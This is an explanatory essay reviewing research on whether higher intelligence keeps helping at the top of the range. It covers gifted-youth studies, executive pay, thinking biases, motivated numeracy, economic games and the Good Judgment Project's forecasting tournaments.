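*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested whether intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point, often put at an IQ of about 120, as some people infer from findings like the Swedish plateau. It found no such point. The paper used four long-running studies that had followed 48,558 people in the US and UK from youth, and compared early test scores with later education, work, health and social life. For most outcomes, higher ability went with better results along a roughly straight line. Allowing the line to curve added only 0.001 on average to the share of variance explained.

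This is good evidence against a threshold at 120 but weaker evidence about higher ones. If an outcome correlated with ability at about 0.5 and the benefit of ability stopped at an IQ of 120, a curve that captured this perfectly would explain about 0.6 percentage points more of the variance than a straight line. If the benefit stopped at 130, the improvement would be only about 0.1 percentage points, because so few people score that high. A representative sample of 48,558 contains about 490 people in the top 1 percent and about five in the top hundredth of a percent.

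The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth fills much of this gap. The psychologist Julian Stanley started it in 1971 to find exceptionally able children and follow them through life. Most ability tests are too easy to tell such children apart, so by age 13 they took the SAT, a US college admission test for people several years older. The top 1 percent starts at an IQ of about 135 and the top hundredth of a percent at about 156, so ability can differ widely even within the top 1 percent.

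Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,975 participants in the top 1 percent for 20 years. Even within this group, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to earn doctorates, hold patents and get tenure at a leading university. One possible explanation is that high scorers get into better courses, and the resulting credentials lead to their later success. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tested this in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* by comparing 1,586 participants with others who had the same level of degree. Whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely than others with the same level of degree to have a patent or a scientific publication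 by middle age.

The kind of ability also mattered. In a sample of 2,409 people, the same three researchers found that those relatively stronger in mathematics tended toward patents and science, while those relatively stronger in verbal ability tended toward novels and the humanities.

The children in these studies and their families had volunteered for a talent search, and a 13-year-old with a very high mathematics score may also have more interest in mathematics and better teaching. Earning one patent or publishing one paper is also a much smaller achievement than changing a field. But if ability stopped mattering above an IQ of 120, or 135, scores at 13 should not have predicted these outcomes.

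Swedish data also provide some evidence against a threshold. Adams and colleagues split the men with the top cognitive score into four groups, each about 1 percent of the population. Among the chief executives in these groups, pay kept rising with ability in a nearly straight line.

### How ability can keep helping while top earners level off

Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the ability of people at each income level, whereas the researchers who studied precocious children measured how well people at each level of ability did. Average ability can level off or even fall as income rises, even while success keeps rising with ability.

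In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are highly able. If 40 percent of the able and 5 percent of the others enter a well-paid profession, the professionals include 40 able people and 45 others, so 47 percent of them are highly able. A few people make a fortune instead, through an inherited firm or a company that took off at the right moment. If this happens to 2 percent of the able and 1 percent of the others, the very rich include 2 able people and 9 others, so only 18 percent of them are highly able. In this example, high ability doubles a person's chance of getting rich, yet the very rich are less able on average than the professionals.

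If income were the sum of ability and luck, and both followed a bell curve, average ability would rise in a straight line with income all the way up. A plateau requires something that matters more at the top than lower down. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains one candidate, a model Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu proposed in 2012. In the model, each success makes the next one more likely. People of middling skill are far more common than people of great skill, so enough of them get an early lucky break and build on it to outnumber the most skilled at the very top. Keuschnigg and colleagues attribute the plateau to this kind of cumulative luck, together with family advantages.

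Other Swedish evidence suggests that high pay often rewards something besides cognitive ability. In Adams's data, finance professionals earned nearly twice as much as engineers but scored 0.4 SD lower on the cognitive test. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that pay in Swedish finance had surged with no improvement in its workers' talent. Heirs who ran a family firm averaged 0.3 SD above the population in cognitive ability, compared with 0.6 for chief executives of firms outside family control. Part of that gap reflects the smaller size of family firms, but some of it remained after Adams and colleagues adjusted for size. The three traits explained only part of the difference in pay between the professions and the rest of the population, and about a tenth of the pay premium for chief executives of the largest firms.

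Preferences also affect who reaches the top. A gifted mathematician who takes a university post gives up a good deal of income, and so will look unsuccessful in a study of earnings but successful in a study of publications.

Patents and scientific papers depend more directly on solving hard problems. Money and connections help inventors too, but inheriting a company doesn't give someone the ability to invent. Terviö cites a Finnish study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which about 7 percent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of men below the median.

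### What an occupation's average score can't show

The average scores in Dal Bó's table don't show how much better a person would do a job with more ability, so the table doesn't rank jobs by how much intelligence helps in them. If it did, it would mean that doctors need intelligence most and that running a large company calls for rather less. Barak and Edelman use the table as such a ranking in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, as part of an argument about AI and long-term strategy.

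To see why, suppose a hospital and a company each hire the best 1 percent of a large population. A doctor's performance depends only on cognitive ability, *C*. A manager's depends on cognitive ability and on personality, *P*, with personality counting twice as much:

doctor's performance = *C*

manager's performance = *C* + 2*P*

Both traits are measured in standard deviations (SDs), follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other. An extra SD of cognitive ability adds one unit of performance in either job.

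The top 1 percent on a bell curve average 2.67 SDs above the mean, so the doctors average that on cognitive ability and the managers average it on their combined score. The combined score has an SD of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, so it correlates with cognitive ability at 1/2.24, or 0.45. The managers' average cognitive ability is therefore 0.45 × 2.67, or about 1.2 SDs above the mean. The doctors are ahead by almost 1.5 SDs, although ability is worth the same in both jobs.

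If each trait becomes twice as valuable to the company, a manager's performance is 2*C* + 4*P*. The company still hires the same people, because doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. The managers' average cognitive ability is still 1.2, even though an extra SD of it is worth twice as much in the company as in the hospital. The average depends on how much ability counts *relative to* the other traits that get people hired.

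The 2-to-1 weighting is close to what Adams and colleagues estimated for chief executives, which was 58 percent for the psychologist's rating and 31 percent for cognitive ability. The example leaves out that able people also tend to score higher on the psychologist's rating, which narrows the gap, and that companies can't hire people who would rather be doctors. Medical schools also select heavily on grades, so doctors would probably have high cognitive scores even if their work required less ability.

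Comparing people within an occupation has a related problem. In the example, someone of average cognitive ability needs a personality score of 2.6 to be hired as a manager, while someone 2 SDs above average needs only 1.6. The most intelligent managers therefore tend to have personalities less suited to the job, which partly offsets their advantage in ability. Cognitive ability correlates with managerial performance at 0.45 across the whole population, but at only about 0.15 among the managers the company hired. This is a more severe form of the range restriction that complicates the studies of job performance.

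The same problem affects the most direct evidence on whether cleverer chief executives run companies better. Adams and colleagues followed about 1,700 chief executives who had run at least two firms, and looked for features that each executive seemed to carry from firm to firm. More intelligent executives borrowed more and made more acquisitions. Their firms' operating returns were slightly lower, by 0.8 percentage points of assets for each extra SD of ability. This result is only just statistically significant, and Adams and colleagues suspect the reason is that struggling firms seek out abler executives. The three traits explained almost none of the differences in how the executives ran their firms.

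## Do more intelligent people make better decisions?

A company's profits are a poor guide to how well its chief executive makes decisions, because they also depend on luck and on the state of the firm beforehand. A good decision is one that suits the person's goals and the evidence available at the time, however it turns out. Paying $10 for a 60 percent chance of $30 is a good bet because it returns $18 on average, but it still loses four times in ten. People make decisions such as choosing a career or starting a war too rarely for luck to average out, so psychologists usually study decision-making with made-up problems whose best answer they can work out in advance.

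They also distinguish the ability to reason well from the disposition to do it. People taking an intelligence test know they face a problem and should try hard. Someone choosing a pension or reading about a new law gets no such warning and may go with the first answer that comes to mind. The distinction resembles the one between maximum and typical performance at work.

### Which errors shrink with ability

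More able people are less prone to belief bias, the mistake of thinking an argument is valid because its conclusion is believable. For example, if all living things need water and roses need water, it doesn't follow that roses are living things, because concrete needs water too. Many people think it does follow, because they already know that roses are living things. In experiments that Keith Stanovich and Richard West published in 1998, students' success on arguments of this kind correlated at between 0.4 and 0.5 with their SAT scores.

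However, greater cognitive ability does not seem to reduce people's bias toward their own side. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008), some participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51 percent thought Germany should ban it. The bias was about as large among participants above the median in cognitive ability as among those below it. In related studies, Stanovich and West found own-side bias on 15 other questions. For example, smokers were less inclined than nonsmokers to say that secondhand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller in the more able group on any of the 15 questions.

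Their explanation is that a person has to notice that a belief is getting in the way before ability can help set it aside. Experimenters who use logic problems tell people outright to ignore whether the statements are true, but nobody told the participants in the car study to ignore where the car came from.

If that is right, more able people should also be just as prone to other errors when nothing draws attention to them, and they often are. Stanovich and West found no correlation between ability and several of the best-known biases, including framing effects, in which people respond differently to the same facts in different words. A doctor might tell one group of patients that 90 percent survive an operation and another group that 10 percent die. An able person who heard both descriptions would probably notice that they are equivalent, but each patient hears only one, and most real decisions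 also come in only one version. The British Psychological Society's article on this research, *What intelligence tests miss*, lists framing, anchoring and the neglect of base rates among the biases that are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem.

The participants were mostly university students, but correcting for their narrow range of ability wouldn't raise a correlation of zero. A better reason for caution is that own-side bias may not be a stable trait. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023), people who are very biased about one issue are not especially biased about others. Some beliefs reliably attract more bias than others. General ability can't correlate with a general tendency towards own-side bias if people don't have one.

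Stanovich and Toplak also report that a questionnaire about open-mindedness, with items such as whether changing one's mind is a sign of weakness, predicts performance on all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking. On 17 of them, it improves on predictions made from ability tests alone. It also helps predict who forecasts well. But it doesn't predict own-side bias, which open-minded people are supposed to avoid. Stanovich and Toplak call this "disconcerting" and suggest that detaching from a conviction is far harder than detaching from an ordinary belief. Most people would readily give up the belief that health care is the second-largest item in the US budget if they saw figures that contradicted it. They would be slower to give up the view that Americans spend too much on health care, partly because no figure could settle it.

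More able people may not always reason better by suppressing their first thought, because sometimes that thought may already be the statistical answer. Thompson and colleagues (2018) gave 224 people problems in which a stereotype pointed to one answer and the statistics to another, and told them which of the two to use. Less able people did better when told to use the stereotype, while more able people did better when told to use the statistics. The statistics also interfered with more able people's answers when they were supposed to use the stereotype. A strict deadline didn't change these results.

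### The Cognitive Reflection Test

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used this and two similar questions to test the "ability or disposition" to resist the first answer that comes to mind. Scores predicted how people chose between gambles and between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The connection was sometimes so strong that Frederick thought the preferences could almost serve as a measure of ability. It is less clear whether high scorers' preferences are better. A person who needs the rent on Friday may have good reason to turn down an excellent return for waiting a month, even though doing so looks like a mistake.

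Researchers disagree about what the Cognitive Reflection Test measures. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (Toplak et al., 2011) found that scores on the test correlated substantially with cognitive ability. Scores also predicted errors on other reasoning problems after the study accounted for intelligence, thinking dispositions and executive function (the capacity to control attention and suppress responses). The paper concluded that the test captures mental laziness, which intelligence tests don't because they contain no tempting wrong answers.

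Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that the questions also require arithmetic. Someone who suspects that 10 cents is wrong still has to find a price *x* for which *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10. A wrong answer could therefore come from either haste or poor math skills.

Measurement error could also explain the extra prediction that Toplak and colleagues found. Any short intelligence test measures ability with some error, so adding a second test that measures partly the same ability will improve the prediction even if it captures nothing new, much as weighing a parcel twice gives a better estimate than weighing it once. Their result therefore fits a separate disposition to reflect, but doesn't prove that one exists. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, raise the same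 doubt about tests of rationality in general. These tests correlate with fluid intelligence and, like tests designed to measure it, usually set problems that are new to the people who take them.

### Decision-making competence in everyday life

Puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem matter only if people who solve them also make better decisions in their own lives. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a broader set of tasks, the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery. In one task, people use a stated rule to choose among products that differ in price and features. In another, they decide whether to abandon a plan after spending money on it that they can't recover. The researchers compared people's scores with the bad outcomes they reported that better decisions might have prevented, ranging from missing a flight to bankruptcy.

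People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes. The relationship remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, so the tasks seem to measure something that ability tests don't. Their later review, *Decision-making competence*, suggests that this might be motivation, experience or control of emotions.

Evidence about age suggests that good decisions depend on more than fluid ability. *Explaining Adult Age Differences in Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2012) found that older adults did worse than younger adults on tasks that need fluid ability, but at least as well on tasks where experience helps.

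The link with life outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems. People reported their own histories, and those who answer a questionnaire carefully may also differ from others in what they remember or admit. Bad outcomes also have causes besides bad decisions. A person with savings can make the same mistake as a person without any and never come near bankruptcy. And because ability tests are imperfect, controlling for a score doesn't fully control for ability, a problem that also affects the Cognitive Reflection Test.

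### Does ability make political bias worse?

A well-known experiment seemed to show that ability can make a bias worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then read about an invented study and judged what it had found. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the figures for gun control:

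| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Anyone who compares 223 with 107, or 223 with 75, will conclude that gun control increases crime. The right comparison, which favors gun control, is between the shares in the last column, which participants had to calculate themselves. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion. Others saw the numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial.

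Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 percent answered the skin cream question correctly, but only 57 percent answered the gun question correctly. Numeracy helped people with the gun question mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their own side than when it suited the other. For less numerate people, the gap was 25 points.

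They thought that people check a result carefully when it looks unwelcome and stop early when it looks welcome, and that able people end up further apart because they get more out of checking. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so even the original data are consistent with a small true difference.

Most later studies failed to replicate the result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports that one independent team had replicated it, in Australia, while six studies had failed to and three had mixed results. The original researchers objected that the failed replications used small samples of whoever was available, which don't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the US population, which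 one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the numbers from the original study and five topics, including guns, immigration and taxes.

People were 9 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, which shows they were biased. More numerate people were more accurate, and by the same amount whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was smaller among the more numerate (2 points) than among the less numerate (19 points), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

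The larger and more representative study deserves more weight, and most of the other replications had similar results. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that numerate people were better at telling two invented studies apart, but couldn't determine whether numeracy changed how much people favored their own side. Ability probably doesn't make people more partisan when they read data, but it doesn't reliably make them less partisan either. Numerate people make fewer mistakes, but most of those mistakes still favor their own side.

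### Games against other people

The right answer in all these tasks is fixed, whereas in business, politics and war it depends on what other people do. Economists study this kind of decision with games played for money.

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested people's reasoning and then had them play a guessing game in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to 70 percent of the group's average. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50 and the target about 35. If everyone expected that and picked 35, the target would be 24.5, and further steps of the same reasoning would bring it closer to 0. Everyone picking 0 is the game's equilibrium, the only outcome in which no player has a reason to change their number.

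Picking 0 at once is usually a mistake, though, because a good player has to think further ahead than the others, but not too much further. If the other two players choose 50 and 35, a player who chooses 0 brings the average down to 28.3 and the target to 19.8, so the player who chose 35 wins. The third player would have won by choosing 17.

The more able players chose numbers closer to the equilibrium and reached it more often. They also earned more, even as play got close to the equilibrium. Gill and Prowse estimated that more able players reasoned more steps ahead on average, and reasoned further ahead when their opponents were more able. Less able players did not make this adjustment. Agreeable and emotionally stable people also learned faster, but personality mattered less than ability.

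Ability also seems to help people cooperate when both sides can gain, as they can in many real dealings but not in the guessing game. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into groups with higher or lower intelligence that were otherwise very similar, and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. The more intelligent groups cooperated much more in the long run. The effect was strong in games where a player could gain immediately by cheating but would lose by it later.

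The best-known game of this kind is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players earn $3 each in every round in which both cooperate and $1 each if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperator gets $5, and the cooperator gets nothing. After every round there is a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose also that one player cooperates until cheated and then always cheats. The other player earns $12 on average (4 × $3) by always cooperating. Cheating from the first round earns $5 and then $1 in each later round, or $8 on average. But cheating a cooperator pays $2 more in the current round, so players who don't look past that round will cheat, and both will end up poorer.

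The members of each group played only one another, so able players also had able partners. The experiment can't show how much one able person would gain among less able people, and some of the gain probably depends on having able partners. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted a partner less when they knew the partner was less able.

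So ability helps in strategic games because able people learn faster what their opponents will do, and able groups are better at sustaining cooperation that benefits all their members. Since the members share that benefit, higher earnings for an able group don't mean that any one member has gained an advantage over the others. An able group may still outperform a less able one, and able rivals may find it easier to unite against a common opponent.

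### High-stakes choices

Players in the games got quick feedback and another try. A government deciding whether to invade, or a board deciding whether to sell the company, gets neither and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Much of the able players' advantage came from learning over repeated rounds, so it would probably be smaller in a single unfamiliar decision. Fast learners might still bring more useful experience to it from earlier decisions.

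Higher stakes could make own-side bias either weaker or stronger. Kahan and colleagues point out that an ordinary voter who is wrong about gun control suffers no consequences from the error, but may lose friends by disagreeing with them. On that account, people who suffer from their own mistakes, as surgeons and investors often do, should be more careful. A political leader suffers some of the consequences of a failed policy but also depends on supporters who share the bias. Important decisions also tend to involve convictions, where neither ability nor open-mindedness has helped much.

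Greater cognitive ability is therefore a poor remedy for own-side bias. Stanovich and Toplak put more hope in institutions whose rules make people reason better than they would alone. A scientist who expects a new drug to work still has to test it against a control group, and a judge has to hear both sides.

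## What makes some people better forecasters than others?

A forecasting tournament is another institution whose rules push people to reason better. Forecasters have to give a probability instead of a vague phrase that a pundit might use, such as "a serious risk", and the organizers score it once they know the outcome. Much of the evidence on who forecasts well comes from one such tournament, which the US government ran from 2011 to 2015.

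### The Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a competition among several research teams to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers online and combined their forecasts.

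IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt between October 3 and November 30, 2011, and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average. Forecasters chose which ones to answer and could revise their answers until the questions closed. Anyone who answered at least 25 in a season got a small payment, regardless of accuracy.

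Mellers and colleagues studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Their average Brier score was 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale, while spreading probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.53. The differences between people lasted. The researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years.

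After each year the project took the top 2 percent of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in elite teams. Some people in any top 2 percent are there by luck, so the group's accuracy should have fallen the next year. Mellers (2015) reports that it didn't, two years in a row. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. This is good evidence of skill, but the elite teams probably improved their members' forecasts, which would have hidden some of the decline.

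The stability of rankings among forecasters in general is less clear. AI Impacts, citing Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of this research, gives correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 for leaderboard ranks in later seasons. So even after a hundred or so questions, a forecaster's rank may depend a good deal on luck.

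Superforecasters became the usual human benchmark for AI systems. According to a Forecasting Research Institute report, AI systems had matched them by July 2026. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examines that report.

### What accurate forecasters had in common

Before the tournament, the volunteers spent about two hours on tests of reasoning, political knowledge and thinking style. The table shows how these and other factors correlated with accuracy in the data from Mellers and colleagues. Positive numbers mean better forecasts.

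| Factor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (several tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Among the individual intelligence tests, Raven's matrices had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.23. It is a measure of fluid intelligence in which people find the rule behind a pattern of shapes. The knowledge tests were lists of true-or-false questions, such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute.

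Teams and training are the only factors in the table shown to affect performance causally, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Teams had about 15 members, who shared articles and argued over the evidence on a website. If half the forecasters were in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means that team members did about 0.6 SD better than people working alone (0.30 / 0.5). An extra SD of intelligence went with a gain of only 0.22 SD, so the gain from joining a team matched the difference associated with nearly three SDs of intelligence in this group. By the same calculation, training improved performance by about a third of an SD. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of teams and training over intelligence, since the intelligence tests were short and the volunteers were already able.

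The training took about an hour, and its effects lasted at least a year. Trainees learned to average several estimates, to watch for wishful thinking, and to start from a comparison class (a set of similar past cases). To forecast whether a president will fall within six months, for example, they might first look up how often presidents in similar positions have fallen that quickly. Forecasts for which trainees reported using comparison classes scored 0.17 on average, compared with 0.26 for the next-best technique (lower is better). Part of that gap may reflect easier questions, because events with many precedents are easier to predict.

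Updating has the largest correlation with accuracy, but the score averaged a person's error over all the days on which they had a forecast standing, so people who kept up with the news gained almost automatically. When Mellers and colleagues scored only the first forecast each person made on a question, the benefit of updating disappeared and the other relationships remained. Frequent updaters apparently didn't start out with better judgment, but they corrected themselves later. Most people rarely did, making an average of 1.58 forecasts per question. Small corrections also seem to work better than large ones. In data that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, the average size of a person's revisions correlated at 0.49 with inaccuracy.

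Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10 percent of the variance in accuracy. Teams and training explained 12 percent, and updating and deliberation time 29 percent. All seven factors together explained 41 percent, which is less than the sum because they overlap. For example, more intelligent people updated their forecasts more often, which accounted for about a third of the relationship between intelligence and accuracy. Some of the apparent effect of effort in the table is therefore due to ability, or possibly to able people enjoying the task more.

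Intelligence also predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on. Raven's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions and at 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had predicted that the correlation would fall if practice narrows the gap between more and less able people. It would also fall if the later questions separated good forecasters from bad ones less well.

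### How intelligent were the superforecasters?

Even the ordinary volunteers were an unusual group. The project required a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the short Raven's test, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and they did about as well as MIT students on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

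Superforecasters scored higher still on both fluid and crystallized intelligence. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the ordinary volunteers above about 70 percent of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and superforecasters above about 80 percent. Those figures look low compared with the Toronto comparison, but even if they are ten percentage points too low, most superforecasters were far below the very top of the range, much like the Swedish chief executives.

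Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, list motivation, stimulating teams and some task-specific skills as other things that set superforecasters apart. One of these skills is scope sensitivity. A dictator is more likely to fall within a year than within three months, yet many people give nearly the same probability for both. Superforecasters also made finer distinctions between probabilities. None of them were experts in the tournament's subjects, which ranged too widely for anyone to master.

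In the same paper, superforecasters did at least as well as regular forecasters and undergraduates across a set of laboratory problems. One problem was to estimate the chance that a 40-year-old woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. One percent of women her age have breast cancer. The test catches 80 percent of cancers, but it also comes back positive for 9.6 percent of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer and about 95 of the 990 without it test positive, so the chance is about 8 percent (8 / 103). People who neglect the base rate, the 1 percent, give far higher answers.

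### Did they beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

People often say that superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than professional analysts who could read classified reports. Mellers, Baker and colleagues repeat the figure and credit it to a 2016 paper by Seth Goldstein and three colleagues.

AI Impacts describes the comparison differently. It says the Good Judgment Project's official forecast, which combined the predictions of many volunteers and gave the best ones more weight, was compared with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a rough probability. The project's forecasts were 25 to 30 percent better, according to a seminar.

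The two sides differed in both their people and their method of combining forecasts. The method seems to have mattered a lot. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed this evidence in 2022 and pointed out that when the project's volunteers traded in a prediction market, they did only about as well as the analysts did in theirs.

The 30 percent figure is reasonable evidence that the project's whole system beat the analysts' whole system. It doesn't show that a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst by that much, or at all. It is still remarkable that amateurs using public sources could keep up with analysts who had access to secret information.

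### Test scores and track records

An organization that wants good forecasters may not have a year to wait for results. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used a later IARPA tournament to study how well tests can replace a track record. The 2018 season had 326 volunteers, and the 2019 season had 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs.

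They used one set of questions to build their predictions and a later set to check them. The table shows how well each kind of information predicted accuracy on the later questions. "Traits" includes intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. They adjusted the track record for how hard the questions were and how early people answered.

| Information used | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
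|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Track record only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once a track record existed, test scores added nothing. A record became the better guide after as few as 20 questions had closed.

Intelligence still matters, but a forecaster's track record already reflects whatever intelligence contributed to it, along with effort, knowledge and habits that no test measured. Similarly, a runner's past times predict the next race better than lung capacity does, and measuring lung capacity adds little once the times are known, because the times already reflect it.

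Even weak predictions of individual skill can be quite useful for weighting a crowd's forecasts. Averaging the 2018 forecasts with equal weights gave a Brier score of 0.271. Giving more weight to people with better test results lowered it to 0.239, and the best scheme, which also used track records, lowered it only slightly more, to 0.236. Among the paid workers, weighting by test results captured about half of the possible gain.

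Comparing the two seasons also suggests that cognitive ability predicts accuracy better when the pool of forecasters is less select. Scores on a number-series test correlated with accuracy at about 0.15 among the volunteers and 0.30 among the paid workers, only 11 percent of whom had a bachelor's degree. The correlation for a short numeracy test rose similarly. A wider range of ability among the paid workers would have this effect, but so would more even effort. The paid workers all had to make at least five forecasts per session, while some of the most able volunteers may have made little effort.

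### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The strongest results for testing come from *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. That is a correlation of about 0.87, far higher than any from the tournaments.

The test includes some real forecasting questions, so part of this result reflects people's forecasting skill on one set of questions predicting their skill on another. But the cognitive tasks also predict accuracy very well on their own. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) analyzed data from the same project. In a pilot with 170 people recruited through Facebook, a combined score on the tasks correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71. In a second study with 1,194 people,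 the correlation was 0.67, which means the score explained 45 percent of the variance in accuracy.

Some of the tasks were familiar, such as Raven's matrices and the Cognitive Reflection Test. Others were closer to what forecasters do:

- **Denominator neglect.** People choose between, say, a bowl with 1 winning ticket in 10 and a bowl with 8 in 100. The second has more winning tickets but a worse chance of winning.
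- **Bayesian updating.** People revise a probability as evidence comes in. In a typical problem, one bag holds 70 percent red chips and another 30 percent, and someone draws from a bag picked at random. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. After three reds and one blue the odds are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84 percent.
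- **Time series.** People look at a sequence of past values and extend it.

The denominator neglect test takes only two or three minutes, and scores on it alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5. A 17-minute set of quick tests correlated at 0.61 in the pilot, compared with 0.70 for a simple average of the full 103-minute battery.

According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predict forecasting accuracy even after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. This fits the tournament results, where an hour of training in similar skills improved forecasts. As with the Cognitive Reflection Test, measurement error in the intelligence tests could explain some of the additional predictive power. Still, the tasks used to test these skills seem to measure something that people can partly learn.

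The correlations are much higher than in the Good Judgment Project, partly because a wider range of people took part and partly because 20 test scores measure ability more reliably than a few short tests. The forecasting also differed in that participants answered set survey questions about quantities that change over time, such as economic figures. They had no months of news to follow and no teammates, so persistence had much less chance to matter. Extending a series of numbers on a test is also very similar to predicting next month's value of an economic series.

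Careless answers may also have raised the correlation. The scoring rule heavily penalized forecasts that were far off, and someone who clicks through a survey at random will do badly on both the tests and the forecasts. A few such people can raise a correlation a good deal.

The cognitive tests are better at identifying weak forecasters than at ranking strong ones. Merkle and colleagues estimated how much information each test provides about people at different skill levels, and most provided more about those below average. A test can't separate people who all get nearly everything right. The Good Judgment Project's numeracy test was an extreme case. Between 86 and 93 percent of the volunteers got each of its three questions right, and scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at only 0.09.

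Two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, but that cutoff is a poor way to find them if they are rare. Suppose 2 in every 100 people who take the test could be superforecasters. The top quarter would be 25 people and include about 1.3 of those 2, so roughly 95 percent of the people selected would not be potential superforecasters.

Yet the top 20 percent of test takers also made forecasts about as accurate as those of known superforecasters. It seems that many people can match superforecasters on one-off questions of this kind. Much of the superforecasters' lead in the original tournament probably came from things that a one-hour test leaves out, such as following the news for months and arguing with capable teammates.

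### Bias, information and noise

In 2021, Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers published a statistical model that separates three influences on forecasting accuracy. *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. *Information* is how strongly the forecasts move with what happens. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

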